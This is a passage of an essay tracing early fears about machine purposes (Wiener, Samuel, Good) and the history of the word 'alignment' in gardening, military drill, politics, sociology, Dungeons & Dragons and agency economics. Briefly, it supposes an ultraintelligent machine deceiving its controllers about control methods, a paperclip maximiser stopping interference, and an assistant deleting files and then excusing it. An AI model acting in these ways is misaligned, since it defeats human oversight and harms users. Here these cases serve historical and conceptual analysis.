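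So the machine can change its policy a great deal while the definition of winning stays fixed. This is harmless in checkers, because the rules settle who has won and winning is all anyone wanted from the machine. Outside games, people have to define success themselves, and the machine may meet their definition in ways they never considered.

Wiener tried to find such a definition for translation. He proposed that one machine translate an English text into Danish and an independent machine translate it back. The result should be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called the test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that shared a code could pass it while producing Danish that no Dane could read. He did not think linguists could write adequate rules, so he suggested that an expert human translator act as the machine's critic and teach it by exercises, with a linguist still available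 to judge the results.

The checkers program supports the second step of Wiener's argument better than it supports his more dramatic remarks. In 1960 he wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. But Samuel could turn his machine off at any time, and Wiener later acknowledged that Samuel, who was no expert at the game, learned to beat it with some instruction and practice. The program showed that a programmer might fail to foresee a machine's moves, but not that he would be unable to stop them.

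Some researchers considered this unpredictability an advantage. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek finds that early pattern recognition researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for "originality". A machine that could do only what its designers had foreseen would have been much less useful to these researchers.

### Wishes granted literally

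Wiener used three old stories to explain what could go wrong. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem by Goethe, a magician's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, then can't remember the spell that stops it. He nearly drowns before his master comes home. The problem is the same as in the bottle factory. The apprentice does want the water he asks for, but only a limited amount, and he starts the broom without a way to stop it.

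In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a magic paw for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The parents wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking, and use the last wish to send it away. An off switch would not have helped the father, because the harm was done by the time he learned of it. He needed to say beforehand that his son must live. Wiener took the lesson that magic grants exactly what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you ...".

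The father would never have thought of adding that condition, which makes the story more worrying than a case of careless wording. Anyone asking for money takes it for granted that their family should survive, and a person granting the wish would too. People therefore rarely need to say such things to each other, and a list of everything they don't want would have no obvious end.

Wiener's remaining story fits his argument less well. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and releases a genie who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman survives by tricking the genie back into the jar. Wiener included the story among tales of literal-minded magic, but the genie grants no wish and misunderstands nothing. Because the danger comes from a servant's hostility, the story is much closer to Frankenstein's monster than to the monkey's paw.

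In his 1964 *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck listed the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction as examples of an ancient fear that human inventions might destroy their makers. Stuart Russell later used King Midas to make a point like Wiener's.

Stories can't show how likely a disaster is, and horror writers choose their endings. Wiener's tales do show that a disaster doesn't require a wicked character or magic with plans of its own. Samuel replied to him on this point.

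### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Samuel's answer, which he called a refutation, on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

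This is a good answer to the fisherman's genie and to the part of Wiener's article about slavery. Wiener had argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that nobody can be completely both. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman owners, and that increasingly capable machines were bringing closer the domination that Butler had foreseen. But the comparison is much weaker if machines have no wishes of their own, because the Greek slave's wishes gave him a reason to manage his master.

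The argument about purposes still holds, because it assumes nothing that Samuel denied. Even if a machine pursues only what its programmer specified, the programmer may have specified the wrong thing. The broom had no will, and the bottle factory ran as programmed. The "subsidiary" intentions in Samuel's account could also do harm, since a machine that correctly derives intermediate steps from a mistaken goal may derive very bad ones.

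Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in could mean that the programmer's instructions determine everything the machine does, or that the programmer also knows what it will do. The first can be true without the second. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has, in a sense, written down all the theorems, but may not be able to prove a single one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that speakers at computing symposia kept repeating that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought the saying was overused, and gave the example of a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good found this proof better than those the programmers would have thought of.

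Samuel was not persuaded. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) later drafted comments on an older paper by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In them he complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also accused those who shared Wiener's view of blaming the computer for human failings.

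Yet Samuel thought one remark in the older paper was still valid. In 1952 Wiener had written that machines threatened people as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any will of their own. So the two men agreed on where the danger would come from. Samuel was probably right that programmers deserved the blame, but blaming them doesn't make a badly specified machine safer. His appeal to experience was stronger, because by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and no disaster of the kind Wiener described had occurred. But people could still interrupt and correct most of those machines, so the main condition of Wiener's argument had seldom been met.

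### Good's docile machine

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a 1959 report for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he predicted that machines would eventually design better machines, and that the resulting "explosion" could lead to a utopia or to human extermination. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He seems to have assumed people would simply do this, whereas Wiener thought choosing and describing the aim was the hard part.

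In his 1962 essay, Good considered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He pointed out that homing missiles already behaved as if they had motives, though he thought machines might turn out to have feelings. He wanted a single advanced machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He supposed that if the Americans and the Russians each built one first, the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

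Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), most of which is about how the brain might store meaning and memories. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

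Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Omitting the condition makes Good sound more confident than he was, and omitting the opening claim makes him sound more alarmed.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his premises don't guarantee it. If each machine improves on the previous one by a tenth, the gains grow without limit. If each gain is half the size of the last, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one is true in both cases. In 1962 he had admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

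The condition about docility raises a harder problem. Good hoped to learn from the machine how to control it, but its first designers would have to make it docile without that advice. They would also have to judge the advice, and they might not be able to tell if an ultraintelligent machine proposed a method of control that didn't work. Good did not explain how to meet the condition, and Wiener's remark about slaves implies that nobody could meet it completely. Samuel's reply offers some comfort, since a machine with no wishes of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone. But a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal might have a reason, if honest advice would lead people to change that goal.

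In the next lines, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction.

### Their words, and their place among the ancestors

None of these writers called the problem alignment. The table shows the language they used instead.

| Writer | What might go wrong | Words for the relation between people and machines |
|---|---|---|
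| Butler, 1863 | People improve machines until the machines become the superior race | "subservience", "supremacy", "interests" |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outthink people and rule them | "take control" |
| Wiener, 1960 | A machine carries out a purpose that people did not really want | "purpose", "subservient", "obeyed" |
| Good, 1962, and Good, 1965 | A machine becomes too intelligent for people to control | "motivated", "docile", "control" |

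The word "align" does not appear in Butler's letter, Wiener's article, Good's 1962 essay, or the passages where Turing and Good discuss control. Wiener used a similar image of mechanical fit when he wrote that people and machines work on different time scales and "do not gear together without serious difficulties", though he was describing speed, not values. Samuel did use "aligned" in his 1981 comments, where he wrote that Wiener had "aligned himself with" the gadgeteers he criticised, meaning that Wiener had joined their side.

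Later researchers have cited all four as forerunners. Gabriel and Großmann both cite Wiener's 1960 article. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the alignment problem as a refinement of old fears like Butler's and names Turing and Good among those who speculated about it early. It also says Good influenced the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the "singularity" drew heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

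Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler, and Good's 1962 essay opened with Turing and cited Samuel's checkers program. These references are documentary evidence that the worry about machines taking over passed from one writer to another before the field existed. The worry was called the "alignment problem" only in hindsight, and the name fits some of these texts better than others. Wiener asked whether a machine's purpose matches what people want, which is very close to the modern question. The name fits Butler less well, because his machines might have had purposes that matched what people wanted and still become their masters.

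Later writers also combined fears that had been separate. Wiener's argument applied to any machine that people could not correct in time, and he thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long while. Good's argument was about a machine far more intelligent than any person. In the 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole Earth into a factory and stops anyone from interfering. The example combines a goal like that of Wiener's bottle factory with the intelligence of Good's machine, though the resemblance doesn't show that Bostrom took it from Wiener.

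## Older meanings: lines, political sides and social conduct

In 1693 John Evelyn, an English diarist and gardener, published a translation of a French gardening manual. French workmen stretched cords between spikes to set walls, banks and rows of trees in straight lines. The French verb for this was *aligner*, from *ligne*, a line, but English had no single word for it. Evelyn turned the verb into "aline" and called the workmen "aliners". Murray (1888), in *A New English Dictionary on Historical Principles*, now the *Oxford English Dictionary*, took his earliest quotation for the verb from Evelyn, and also quoted his view that English gardeners would do well to adopt both words.

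According to Quword's *Word Origins Dictionary*, "align" meant "to copulate" in the early fifteenth century, and writers used it of wolves and dogs. In the French of medieval England, *aligné* could describe a person as worthy or true to character, and the *Anglo-Norman Dictionary* has an example of "true to character" from about 1170. This moral sense does not appear to be the source of the modern English verb, which Murray derived from modern French and whose early examples are about walls and soldiers.

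### From straight lines to parts that fit

Several of the earliest English examples of the noun come from drill manuals. *Alignment or alinement?* (2010) reports a search of scanned books that found it in William Dalrymple's *Tacticks* of 1787, where one division of infantry marks the line on which the others form up. In the cavalry regulations of 1795, an adjutant and two quartermasters on horseback marked the "allignment" and the regiment trotted into it. The word was still unfamiliar to many readers. In a 1785 paper, the geologist James Hutton wrote of the "alinement (if I may be allowed the expression)" of quartz crystals. Neither Samuel Johnson's dictionary nor Noah Webster's of 1828 included the word.

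In Murray's New English Dictionary, the earliest quotation for "alignment" in the sense of soldiers in a line dates from 1808, more than twenty years after Dalrymple's manual. A dictionary's first date is only the earliest its editors found, and people may have used the word for decades before that.

During the nineteenth century, surveyors and engineers began to use "alignment" for the course of a road or railway on the ground, as distinct from its slopes. Rifle instructors taught recruits to align the sights with the target. An American patent of 1896 describes a fire-alarm box in which a lug on a wheel had to be "in alinement with" a lever to trip it. Here the parts had to meet, whether or not they formed a neat line. Merriam-Webster now defines the noun especially as "the proper positioning or state of adjustment of parts" in relation to each other. "Proper" implies a standard, such as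 the manufacturer's figures for a car's wheels.

### Taking sides

An 1877 quotation in the New English Dictionary comes close to the political sense. In a history of the Crimean War, A. W. Kinglake described the array in which the British admiral Dundas "consented to align with the French". Kinglake was writing about the position of ships, but Dundas had agreed to line up beside an ally.

Webster's dictionary of 1913 still listed only physical meanings, involving troops, squadrons, railways and other lines. Quword's dictionary dates the international political sense of "align" to 1934, and Merriam-Webster dates "unaligned" to about the same year. The political sense probably grew out of the military one, since armies that line up together are on the same side. But neither Quword nor Merriam-Webster quotes a passage showing this shift, and speakers may have made it well before 1934.

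The grammar also changed, from a gardener aligning trees to people aligning themselves, as in the American Heritage Dictionary (2022) example of some who "aligned themselves with the free traders". People can also stop siding with someone when it no longer suits them, and their reasons for taking a side can differ completely from those of their allies. Two people who side with the same third person may detest each other, whereas two trees in line with the same cord are also in line with each other.

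During the Korean War, India was aligned with Washington on North Korea's attack and with Moscow on Communist China's seat at the United Nations. *Non-Alignment from New Delhi to Korea, 1949-53* (2025) describes how India, Burma and the United States all backed the UN when North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. Burma, a small country on China's border, hoped that the UN would defend it too if necessary. In July the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a peace deal that would give Communist China its seat. Stalin welcomed the proposal, but the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, rejected it.

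That winter India and other Asian states proposed a ceasefire, and the United States agreed to support it. Acheson later explained that he had done so "in the fervent hope and belief that the Chinese would reject it". The Chinese did reject it, and America's allies then joined the United States in condemning China. India and the United States would have looked aligned to anyone counting votes on the ceasefire, although the Indians wanted it to succeed and Acheson expected it to fail. Users of an AI system that has behaved well so far face a similar problem, because its behaviour may fit several different goals.

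Nehru said in a 1946 broadcast that India would keep away from "groups, aligned against one another". In this political sense, people can be aligned *against* somebody, which would make little sense for objects in a row, such as trees. He also said that staying out of blocs didn't prevent India from being closer to some countries than to others. In the late 1940s, the pressure on India, Burma and Indonesia to choose a side came mostly from communists, so in practice refusing meant friendly relations with the West. Mao Zedong considered Nehru a stooge of the imperialists. The Korean War then drew the three governments away from Washington.

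The noun "non-alignment" came later than the policy. Boris Buden's glossary entry on alignment credits the Indian diplomat V. K. Krishna Menon with coining it in 1953, and Merriam-Webster dates the first use of "nonaligned" to 1954 and "nonalignment" to 1955. The Non-Aligned Movement took shape at meetings in Yugoslavia in 1956 and 1961. Its members disliked the word "neutral", which suggested Sweden or Switzerland, and described their policy as "independent and active". A non-aligned state could still hold strong opinions about who was in the wrong. According to History Workshop's *The Non-Aligned Manifesto*, Krishna Menon told the UN in 1960 that India opposed blocs "because blocs mean isolation".

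### Repairing the fit between conduct and culture

Sociologists used the word for the everyday way people adjust their actions to one another. The American sociologist Herbert Blumer named symbolic interactionism, the study of how people interpret each other's behaviour and act on the interpretation. "Each individual aligns his action to the action of others", Blumer wrote in 1962, in a passage quoted in the University of Regina's *Symbolic Interaction Perspectives*. People do this by working out what the others are doing or intend to do. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs do it constantly, each slowing down or turning when the other does.

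Stokes and Hewitt developed the idea in "Aligning Actions" (1976), which is about what people say when something has gone wrong between them or is about to. Other sociologists had studied apologies, excuses and talk about motives separately, and Hewitt and Stokes had written about disclaimers, in which a speaker heads off an objection. (Hutton's "if I may be allowed the expression" is a disclaimer.) Stokes and Hewitt called all of these "aligning actions" because they thought each one restored a fit.

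In the passages reproduced on Language Log, Stokes and Hewitt give alignment "a double meaning". The first, which comes from Blumer, is the fitting together of people's separate acts into joint action. The second, which they considered more important for their purposes, is the fit between what people do and what their culture leads others to expect. They called a failure of this fit "misalignment".

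Suppose a woman arrives forty minutes late for a friend's birthday dinner. The others have waited to order, so she has held up something they were doing together. She has also broken the expectation that people turn up on time for their friends, and someone at the table may be wondering whether she cares. She says she is terribly sorry, but her train stopped in a tunnel. Her friends tell her not to worry, hand her a menu and call the waiter.

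Her remark repaired both kinds of fit. The guests' acts were aligned with one another again, so the dinner could go on, and her conduct again made sense by the group's standards. By apologizing, she acknowledged that she ought to have been on time, and her excuse explained why she wasn't without suggesting that she didn't care. If she had been late because she stopped to help a stranger who had collapsed, she could have justified her lateness rather than excused it, by appealing to a duty that everyone at the table ranks above punctuality.

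She is still forty minutes late, but her friends now understand the lateness differently. The rule about punctuality has also survived, because she treated it as binding even though she had broken it. This helps to explain how a culture can keep rules that its members break every day. The excuse would work even if she had invented the train, provided nobody checked. Stokes and Hewitt defined misalignment of conduct with culture in terms of *perceived* discrepancies, so an excuse that people believe can remove it.

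Erving Goffman had used the noun earlier, in the headings "In-Group Alignments" and "Out-Group Alignments" in his book *Stigma* (1963), as a reader of Language Log pointed out. Goffman was writing about people with a characteristic that others look down on, such as a disability or a criminal record. They may identify with others who share it, or see themselves as the rest of society does. This is closer to taking sides than to making excuses. Stokes and Hewitt drew on Goffman, but in the reproduced passage they list only his works from 1959, 1967 and 1971, so the headings in *Stigma* don't show where they got the word. Blumer's tradition is a likelier source, because they placed their work within it and called alignment "a central metaphor" of its account of how people act together.

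### How close is this to the AI sense?

In the July 2025 Language Log post, Liberman wrote that alignment of conduct with culture was "exactly what is now meant by alignment" in discussions of AI, "or so it seems to me". Both senses of the word concern a gap between what somebody or something does and a standard that comes from people.

But Stokes and Hewitt were writing about repairs, most of which people make with words after the trouble has started. If an AI assistant deleted a user's files and then apologised so gracefully that the user forgave it, the apology would be a successful aligning action by their account. AI researchers would say that the assistant was misaligned when it deleted the files and that the apology did not fix this. They might even be more worried, because a system that is good at excuses could make its faults harder to notice. Wiener feared a machine whose mistake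 nobody perceives in time, and a definition based on perceived discrepancies does not cover that case.

The standards also differ, because Stokes and Hewitt included what people consider typical or probable as well as what they consider desirable. In an office where everyone takes bribes, a clerk who takes one has nothing to explain to colleagues. Few people would want an AI system to meet that standard. Liberman's more cautious wording in the same post, "(almost?) exactly parallel", therefore fits the evidence better than "exactly".

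Having found no citation of the sociologists, Liberman presumed that Yudkowsky had taken the term as a normal part of intellectual language. On that view, the AI sense resembles Stokes and Hewitt's but does not derive from it, and would have come about in much the same way without their article.

### Alignment in Dungeons & Dragons

In 1971 Gary Gygax and Jeff Perren published *Chainmail*, a set of rules for fighting medieval battles with miniature figures. Its fantasy supplement included a table headed "General Line-up" to help players who were "designing orders of battle". The table sorted creatures into Law, Neutral and Chaos. Hobbits and dwarves fought for Law, goblins and dragons for Chaos, and wizards appeared in both lists. Players could roll dice to decide which side a neutral creature would join, and a tie kept it neutral. A pixie could therefore fight for Law in one battle and for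 Chaos in the next without any change in its character. According to the rules, nobody could draw a distinct line between "good" and "evil" creatures. The scheme dates from the first edition, whose lists the blogger rhampton reproduces in *Accidental Discovery from First Fantasy Campaign*.

Gygax and Dave Arneson published Dungeons & Dragons in 1974. As *Alignment (Vol. I, p. 9), Annotated* (2018) points out, its rulebook has a chart that lists creatures under Law, Neutrality and Chaos but doesn't explain these terms. The chart's heading is now "Character Alignment". Grognardia's *Chainmail Alignment Chart* (2012) compares it with the chart in *Chainmail* and finds "no question" that the *Chainmail* chart was the model, despite many differences in detail. A reader of the blog thought that Law and Chaos in *Chainmail* were no different from the Axis and the Allies in a game about the Second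 World War.

"Alignment" clearly descends from "line-up" here, because Gygax worked on both games and the later chart follows the earlier one. The change in wording was small. The charts don't show whether Gygax was thinking of soldiers in a line or countries in a bloc, and he may not have distinguished the two.

To run a battle, players only need to know which side each creature fights on, but a Dungeons & Dragons player may spend months as a single character and has to decide how that character would treat a prisoner or a beggar. In a 1976 article, which the blog post *The Meaning of Law and Chaos in Dungeons & Dragons* (2008) reproduces, Gygax separated good and evil from law and chaos, arguing that strictly enforced rules can be corrupt and that chaos can be friendly and honest. This gave him five alignments instead of three. Paladins, a kind of holy knight, were lawful and good, elves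 chaotic and good, vampires lawful and evil, demons chaotic and evil, and elementals neutral. Later versions allowed a neutral position on each axis separately, which made nine alignments.

Alignment had become a moral category that applied to every character in the game. A demon has an alignment just as a paladin does. Players can't tell whether to trust a character just from knowing that it is "aligned", whereas AI researchers who call a system aligned nearly always mean it as praise.

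In an earlier Language Log post, prompted by a conference's call for papers on AI alignment, Liberman wrote that he suspected "a role for Dungeons & Dragons" in the word's newer and broader uses, because the game had influenced the wider culture since the 1970s. This is plausible, since many programmers grew up with the game, but it would explain why the word was familiar, not why anyone chose it. The wording of MIRI's 2014 drafts, which described AI "aligned with the intentions of its programmers", is also some evidence against the game as the source. A character in the game *has* an alignment, such as lawful good, whereas "aligned *with*" someone's intentions is the ordinary verb. Liberman offered no document connecting the game to the AI term, and he later wrote that its connection with the sociologists' sense was unclear to him too.

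### What the search counts can show

Liberman's earlier post also gives search counts for scholarly works. For each five-year period, he divided the count for "results" by the count for "alignment", so a higher ratio means "alignment" was relatively rarer. The table below inverts his ratio and omits some periods.

| Years | "alignment" | "results" | "alignment" per 100 "results" |
|---|---|---|---|
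| 1970–74 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 1980–84 | 56,900 | 355,000 | 16 |
| 1990–94 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 57 |
| 2000–04 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 81 |
| 2005–09 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 126 |
| 2010–14 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2015–19 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 95 |
| 2020–24 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

The rise ended around 2014. The frequency of "alignment" relative to "results" then fell by two thirds, and its absolute count fell by about a fifth. AI researchers took up the word in that same decade, so their use of it can't be driving the totals.

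Both the rise and the fall are weak evidence, because the search engine's totals are evidently rough estimates, and changes in how it makes them could explain part of the pattern. The figures for 2005 to 2014 imply that more scholarly works contained "alignment" than "results", a word that appears in almost every report of an experiment. The count for "results" also drops between 2005–09 and 2010–14, although researchers were publishing more each year.

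Better totals would still count all the word's meanings together. Biologists align DNA sequences to compare them, astronomers align telescopes, and political scientists write about the alignment of parties. A large rise in any one of these uses could hide a fall in the others. Sorting a few hundred of the works from each period by meaning would show roughly when each meaning became common, but not what the people who first applied the word to AI had been reading.

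## Alignment of interests in economics and management

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that the directors of a joint-stock company, who managed "other people's money", could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as business partners watch over their own. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who tend to think small savings beneath their master's dignity. Jensen and Meckling opened *Theory of the Firm* (1976) with this passage and tried to work out what such carelessness costs and who pays for it.

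In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented how far ownership and control had separated in large companies. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, describe how the diagnosis then changed. Berle and Means worried most about managers who enriched themselves by dealing with their own company, and looked to the law to stop them. Jensen and Meckling considered the comforts that managers buy with the company's money, and emphasised private remedies such as financial incentives. A law against self-dealing makes it risky for a manager to take what he wants, but doesn't change what he wants. A bonus is meant to give him a reason to want what the shareholders want, which people now call aligning interests.

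### Paying someone to act for you

Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, thought that nearly every contract involves a principal and an agent, including the one between a state and the people it governs. He set the problem out mathematically:

1. The principal and the agent agree on a fee schedule *f*, which fixes how the agent's pay depends on the payoff.
2. The agent chooses an act *a* without knowing the state of the world *θ* (the weather, say, or next year's prices).
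3. The act and the state together produce a payoff *w(a, θ)*. The agent receives *f(w)* and the principal keeps the rest.

The principal wants the fee schedule that leaves her best off, given that the agent will choose whatever act suits him. If she could make the fee depend on the act itself, she could pay only for the act she wanted, but Ross assumed that watching the agent that closely would cost too much.

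He then asked when the conflict disappears. His "similarity" condition holds when the fee schedule leads the agent and the principal to rank every gamble the same way. Suppose each gets the same added satisfaction from every doubling of their money, which economists write as log utility. If the agent takes a tenth of the payoff *w*, the principal's utility is log(0.9*w*), which equals log(0.1*w*) + log 9, or the agent's utility plus a constant. Any act that is best for the agent is therefore also best for the principal, even if the agent cares only about their own share.

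But the agent in Ross's model doesn't mind work, so the two parties can disagree only about risk, and a suitable fee can sometimes remove that disagreement. When effort is a burden to the agent but not to the principal, sharing the payoff is no longer enough to align their interests.

In *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick says that he and Ross originated agency theory independently in 1973, Ross in economics and Mitnick in a paper on institutions for a meeting of political scientists. Jensen and Meckling cited Ross and applied the theory to companies. In their best-known argument, a manager who owns his whole firm and spends $1,000 of its money on a better office carpet is $1,000 poorer. If he has sold 60% of the shares, the same carpet costs him only $400, so he'll probably spend more on his office.

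People who buy the shares can anticipate this and will pay less for them. The owner therefore has a reason to reassure them, for instance by hiring independent auditors. Jensen and Meckling counted three agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassurance ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal. They didn't regard the residual loss as proof that something had gone wrong, since removing it might cost more than it was worth.

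They also warned against asking what a firm's objective function should be. They wrote that a firm is a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts and behaves more like a market than a person. If so, aligning a manager's interests with "the company" means aligning them with the interests of some of the people who have contracts with it, and it matters which ones.

### The best contract still leaves a gap

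A simple model shows why an owner may not want to close the gap completely. Suppose she hires someone to sell ice cream from a van. The takings *x* depend on the seller's effort *e* and on the weather:

*x* = *e* + noise

The noise averages zero. The owner can count the takings but can't see the effort, so she pays a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the takings. Effort costs the seller *e*²/2, so each extra hour is more tiring than the last. He also dislikes risk. In the standard model, uncertainty reduces the value of his pay to him by half his risk aversion *r* times its variance. If the noise has variance *σ²*, his pay has variance *b²σ²*.

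A little more effort brings the seller *b* and costs him *e*, so he works until *e* = *b*. The joint surplus, which is what the owner and the seller have to divide between them, is the average takings minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

*b* − *b*²/2 − *rσ²b*²/2

The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. If *rσ²* = 1, the surplus is *b* − *b*².

| Seller's share *b* | Effort | Takings less cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
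|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best share is one half, which produces a surplus of 0.25. If the owner could see the seller's effort, she would pay him a fixed wage on condition that he set *e* = 1. He would bear no risk, and the surplus would be 0.5. Because she can't see his effort, they lose half of that surplus. Half of the loss comes from the work he doesn't do and half from the risk he bears.

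In the last row, the seller keeps all the takings and works exactly as hard as he would if the owner could watch him, so in that sense his incentives are perfectly aligned. But he also carries all the risk of a wet summer, and compensating him for it costs as much as his work is worth. The best share is 1/(1 + *rσ²*), which falls as the weather becomes less predictable or the seller more averse to risk. The best available contract therefore leaves interests partly unaligned, and an owner who insisted on more alignment would be worse off.

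### Economists had the theory before the word

The founding papers describe all this without relying on "align". Ross used "similarity", and Jensen and Meckling, in defining the agency problem, wrote that the principal can "limit divergences from his interest". Earlier, in *Summary and Evaluation*, the last chapter of a book on executives' incomes, Lewellen (1971) noted that most scholars thought nothing now produced "a congruence of managerial and ownership objectives" in large companies, and set out to show that they were wrong.

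Lewellen's main sample was the five highest-paid executives at each of fifty large manufacturers. Leaving out extreme cases, they made about 80 cents after tax from dividends, capital gains and share-based pay for every dollar of fixed earnings in 1940–44, and about $2.80 in 1960–63. Lewellen concluded that an executive would be irrational to pursue policies that hurt the shareholders. The figures are good evidence that executives cared about the share price. But at most of these companies the five executives together held 1% or less of the shares, and a manager who owns 1% pays only $10 of a $1,000 carpet the company buys. A manager can therefore have a lot riding on the company's fortunes and still lose little by wasting its money.

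Ten years later, Eaton and Rosen (1981) used another metaphor in *Agency, Delayed Compensation and the Structure of Executive Remuneration*, where they wrote of "bonding" executives to their firms. They cited a newspaper's complaint about managers who kept old machines running, reported a large profit for a year, and used it to get a job elsewhere. One remedy is to hold back part of a manager's pay until the results of his decisions are known. In their model, a manager who works hard still fails with probability *π*, while one who shirks always fails. The gap between the pay for success and the pay for failure, measured in logarithms, must be at least 1/(*α*(1 − *π*)), where *α* is the weight he gives to income in retirement. A riskier firm therefore has to punish bad results more harshly, including those caused by bad luck.

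By the mid-1980s the economist Oliver Williamson was using "incentive alignment" for the part of contracting that people settle in advance. He used the phrase again in his 2009 prize lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), which places agency theory among the theories that emphasise "ex ante incentive alignment" and contrasts them with theories about how people govern a contract after signing it. By 1990 economists were also writing of aligning the interests of owners and managers as if the phrase needed no explanation. Economists probably began using the word this way in the late 1970s or early 1980s, although somebody may well have done so earlier.

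According to openDemocracy, management consultants suggested share options in the 1950s as a way to top up executives' stagnant pay. Supporters of shareholder value later promoted them again, this time with a promise to "align the interests of managers with shareholders", and executives' pay soared in the 1990s. Options also gave managers a new reason to raise the share price temporarily, and critics blamed options for encouraging the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

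### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The American management scholar Steven Kerr approached the problem through examples instead of equations in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In each case, an organisation rewards one thing while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, so it made sense for a soldier in Vietnam to concentrate on staying alive until then.

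Kerr also described an insurance company that hoped for good work but in effect paid people to turn up. Outstanding employees got a 5% raise, and those rated above average, normally everyone else, got 4%. The difference was too small to be worth the extra effort, and even grossly negligent workers got 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire 4% or 5% raise.

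In the ice-cream model, the owner wants revenue and pays the seller for revenue. The seller works too little, but she wouldn't object to anything he does. Kerr's employees may work very hard at the wrong thing, and a larger bonus would make the problem worse. The folly Kerr describes is therefore closer to Wiener's worry about purposes than the ice-cream model is.

*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, says that Kerr encouraged organisations "to align reward system and desired employee behavior", though "align" is the chapter's word, not Kerr's. It criticises accounting researchers for later reducing the reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence their staff. A teacher may teach well because she likes her students or would be ashamed to teach badly, and bonus formulas don't measure these motives.

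### Strategic alignment

Managers of computer departments meanwhile adopted "alignment" for a problem that need not involve conflicting interests. Henderson and Venkatraman (1990), in *Strategic Alignment*, a working paper that preceded their much-cited 1993 article, argued that information technology had changed from a back-office service into part of how companies compete. One of their examples was American Express, which used electronic imaging to send customers copies of their receipts with each monthly statement, a service that a company would not have planned if it thought of computers only as a way to run the payroll.

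Their model has four parts:

| | Business | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| **External: position in the market** | Business strategy | IT strategy |
| **Internal: how the work gets done** | Organisation, processes and skills | Systems, processes and skills |

"Strategic fit" runs down the columns, between what a company is trying to do in its market and how it is organised internally. "Functional integration" runs across the rows. Henderson and Venkatraman thought it a mistake to check only one pair at a time, because a company's computer systems might suit its present organisation perfectly while its new strategy requires a different organisation. They reserved "strategic alignment" for the relationship among all four parts.

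They also wanted IT strategy to "both shape and support business strategy", so either could change to fit the other. A new technical capability, for example, could be a good reason to change the business's goals.

The subject grew quickly. *A Meta-model of Alignment* cites a 2007 bibliography of 150 papers and traces the early ones to work on planning information systems in the 1970s. *Adaptive AI Alignment* (2024) says AI researchers have largely overlooked this literature, even though it is also about fitting computers to human purposes. If so, they are unlikely to have taken the word from it. The paper also points out that technology alignment is mostly about seizing opportunities, whereas AI alignment concentrates on risks.

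### A reward function as an incomplete contract

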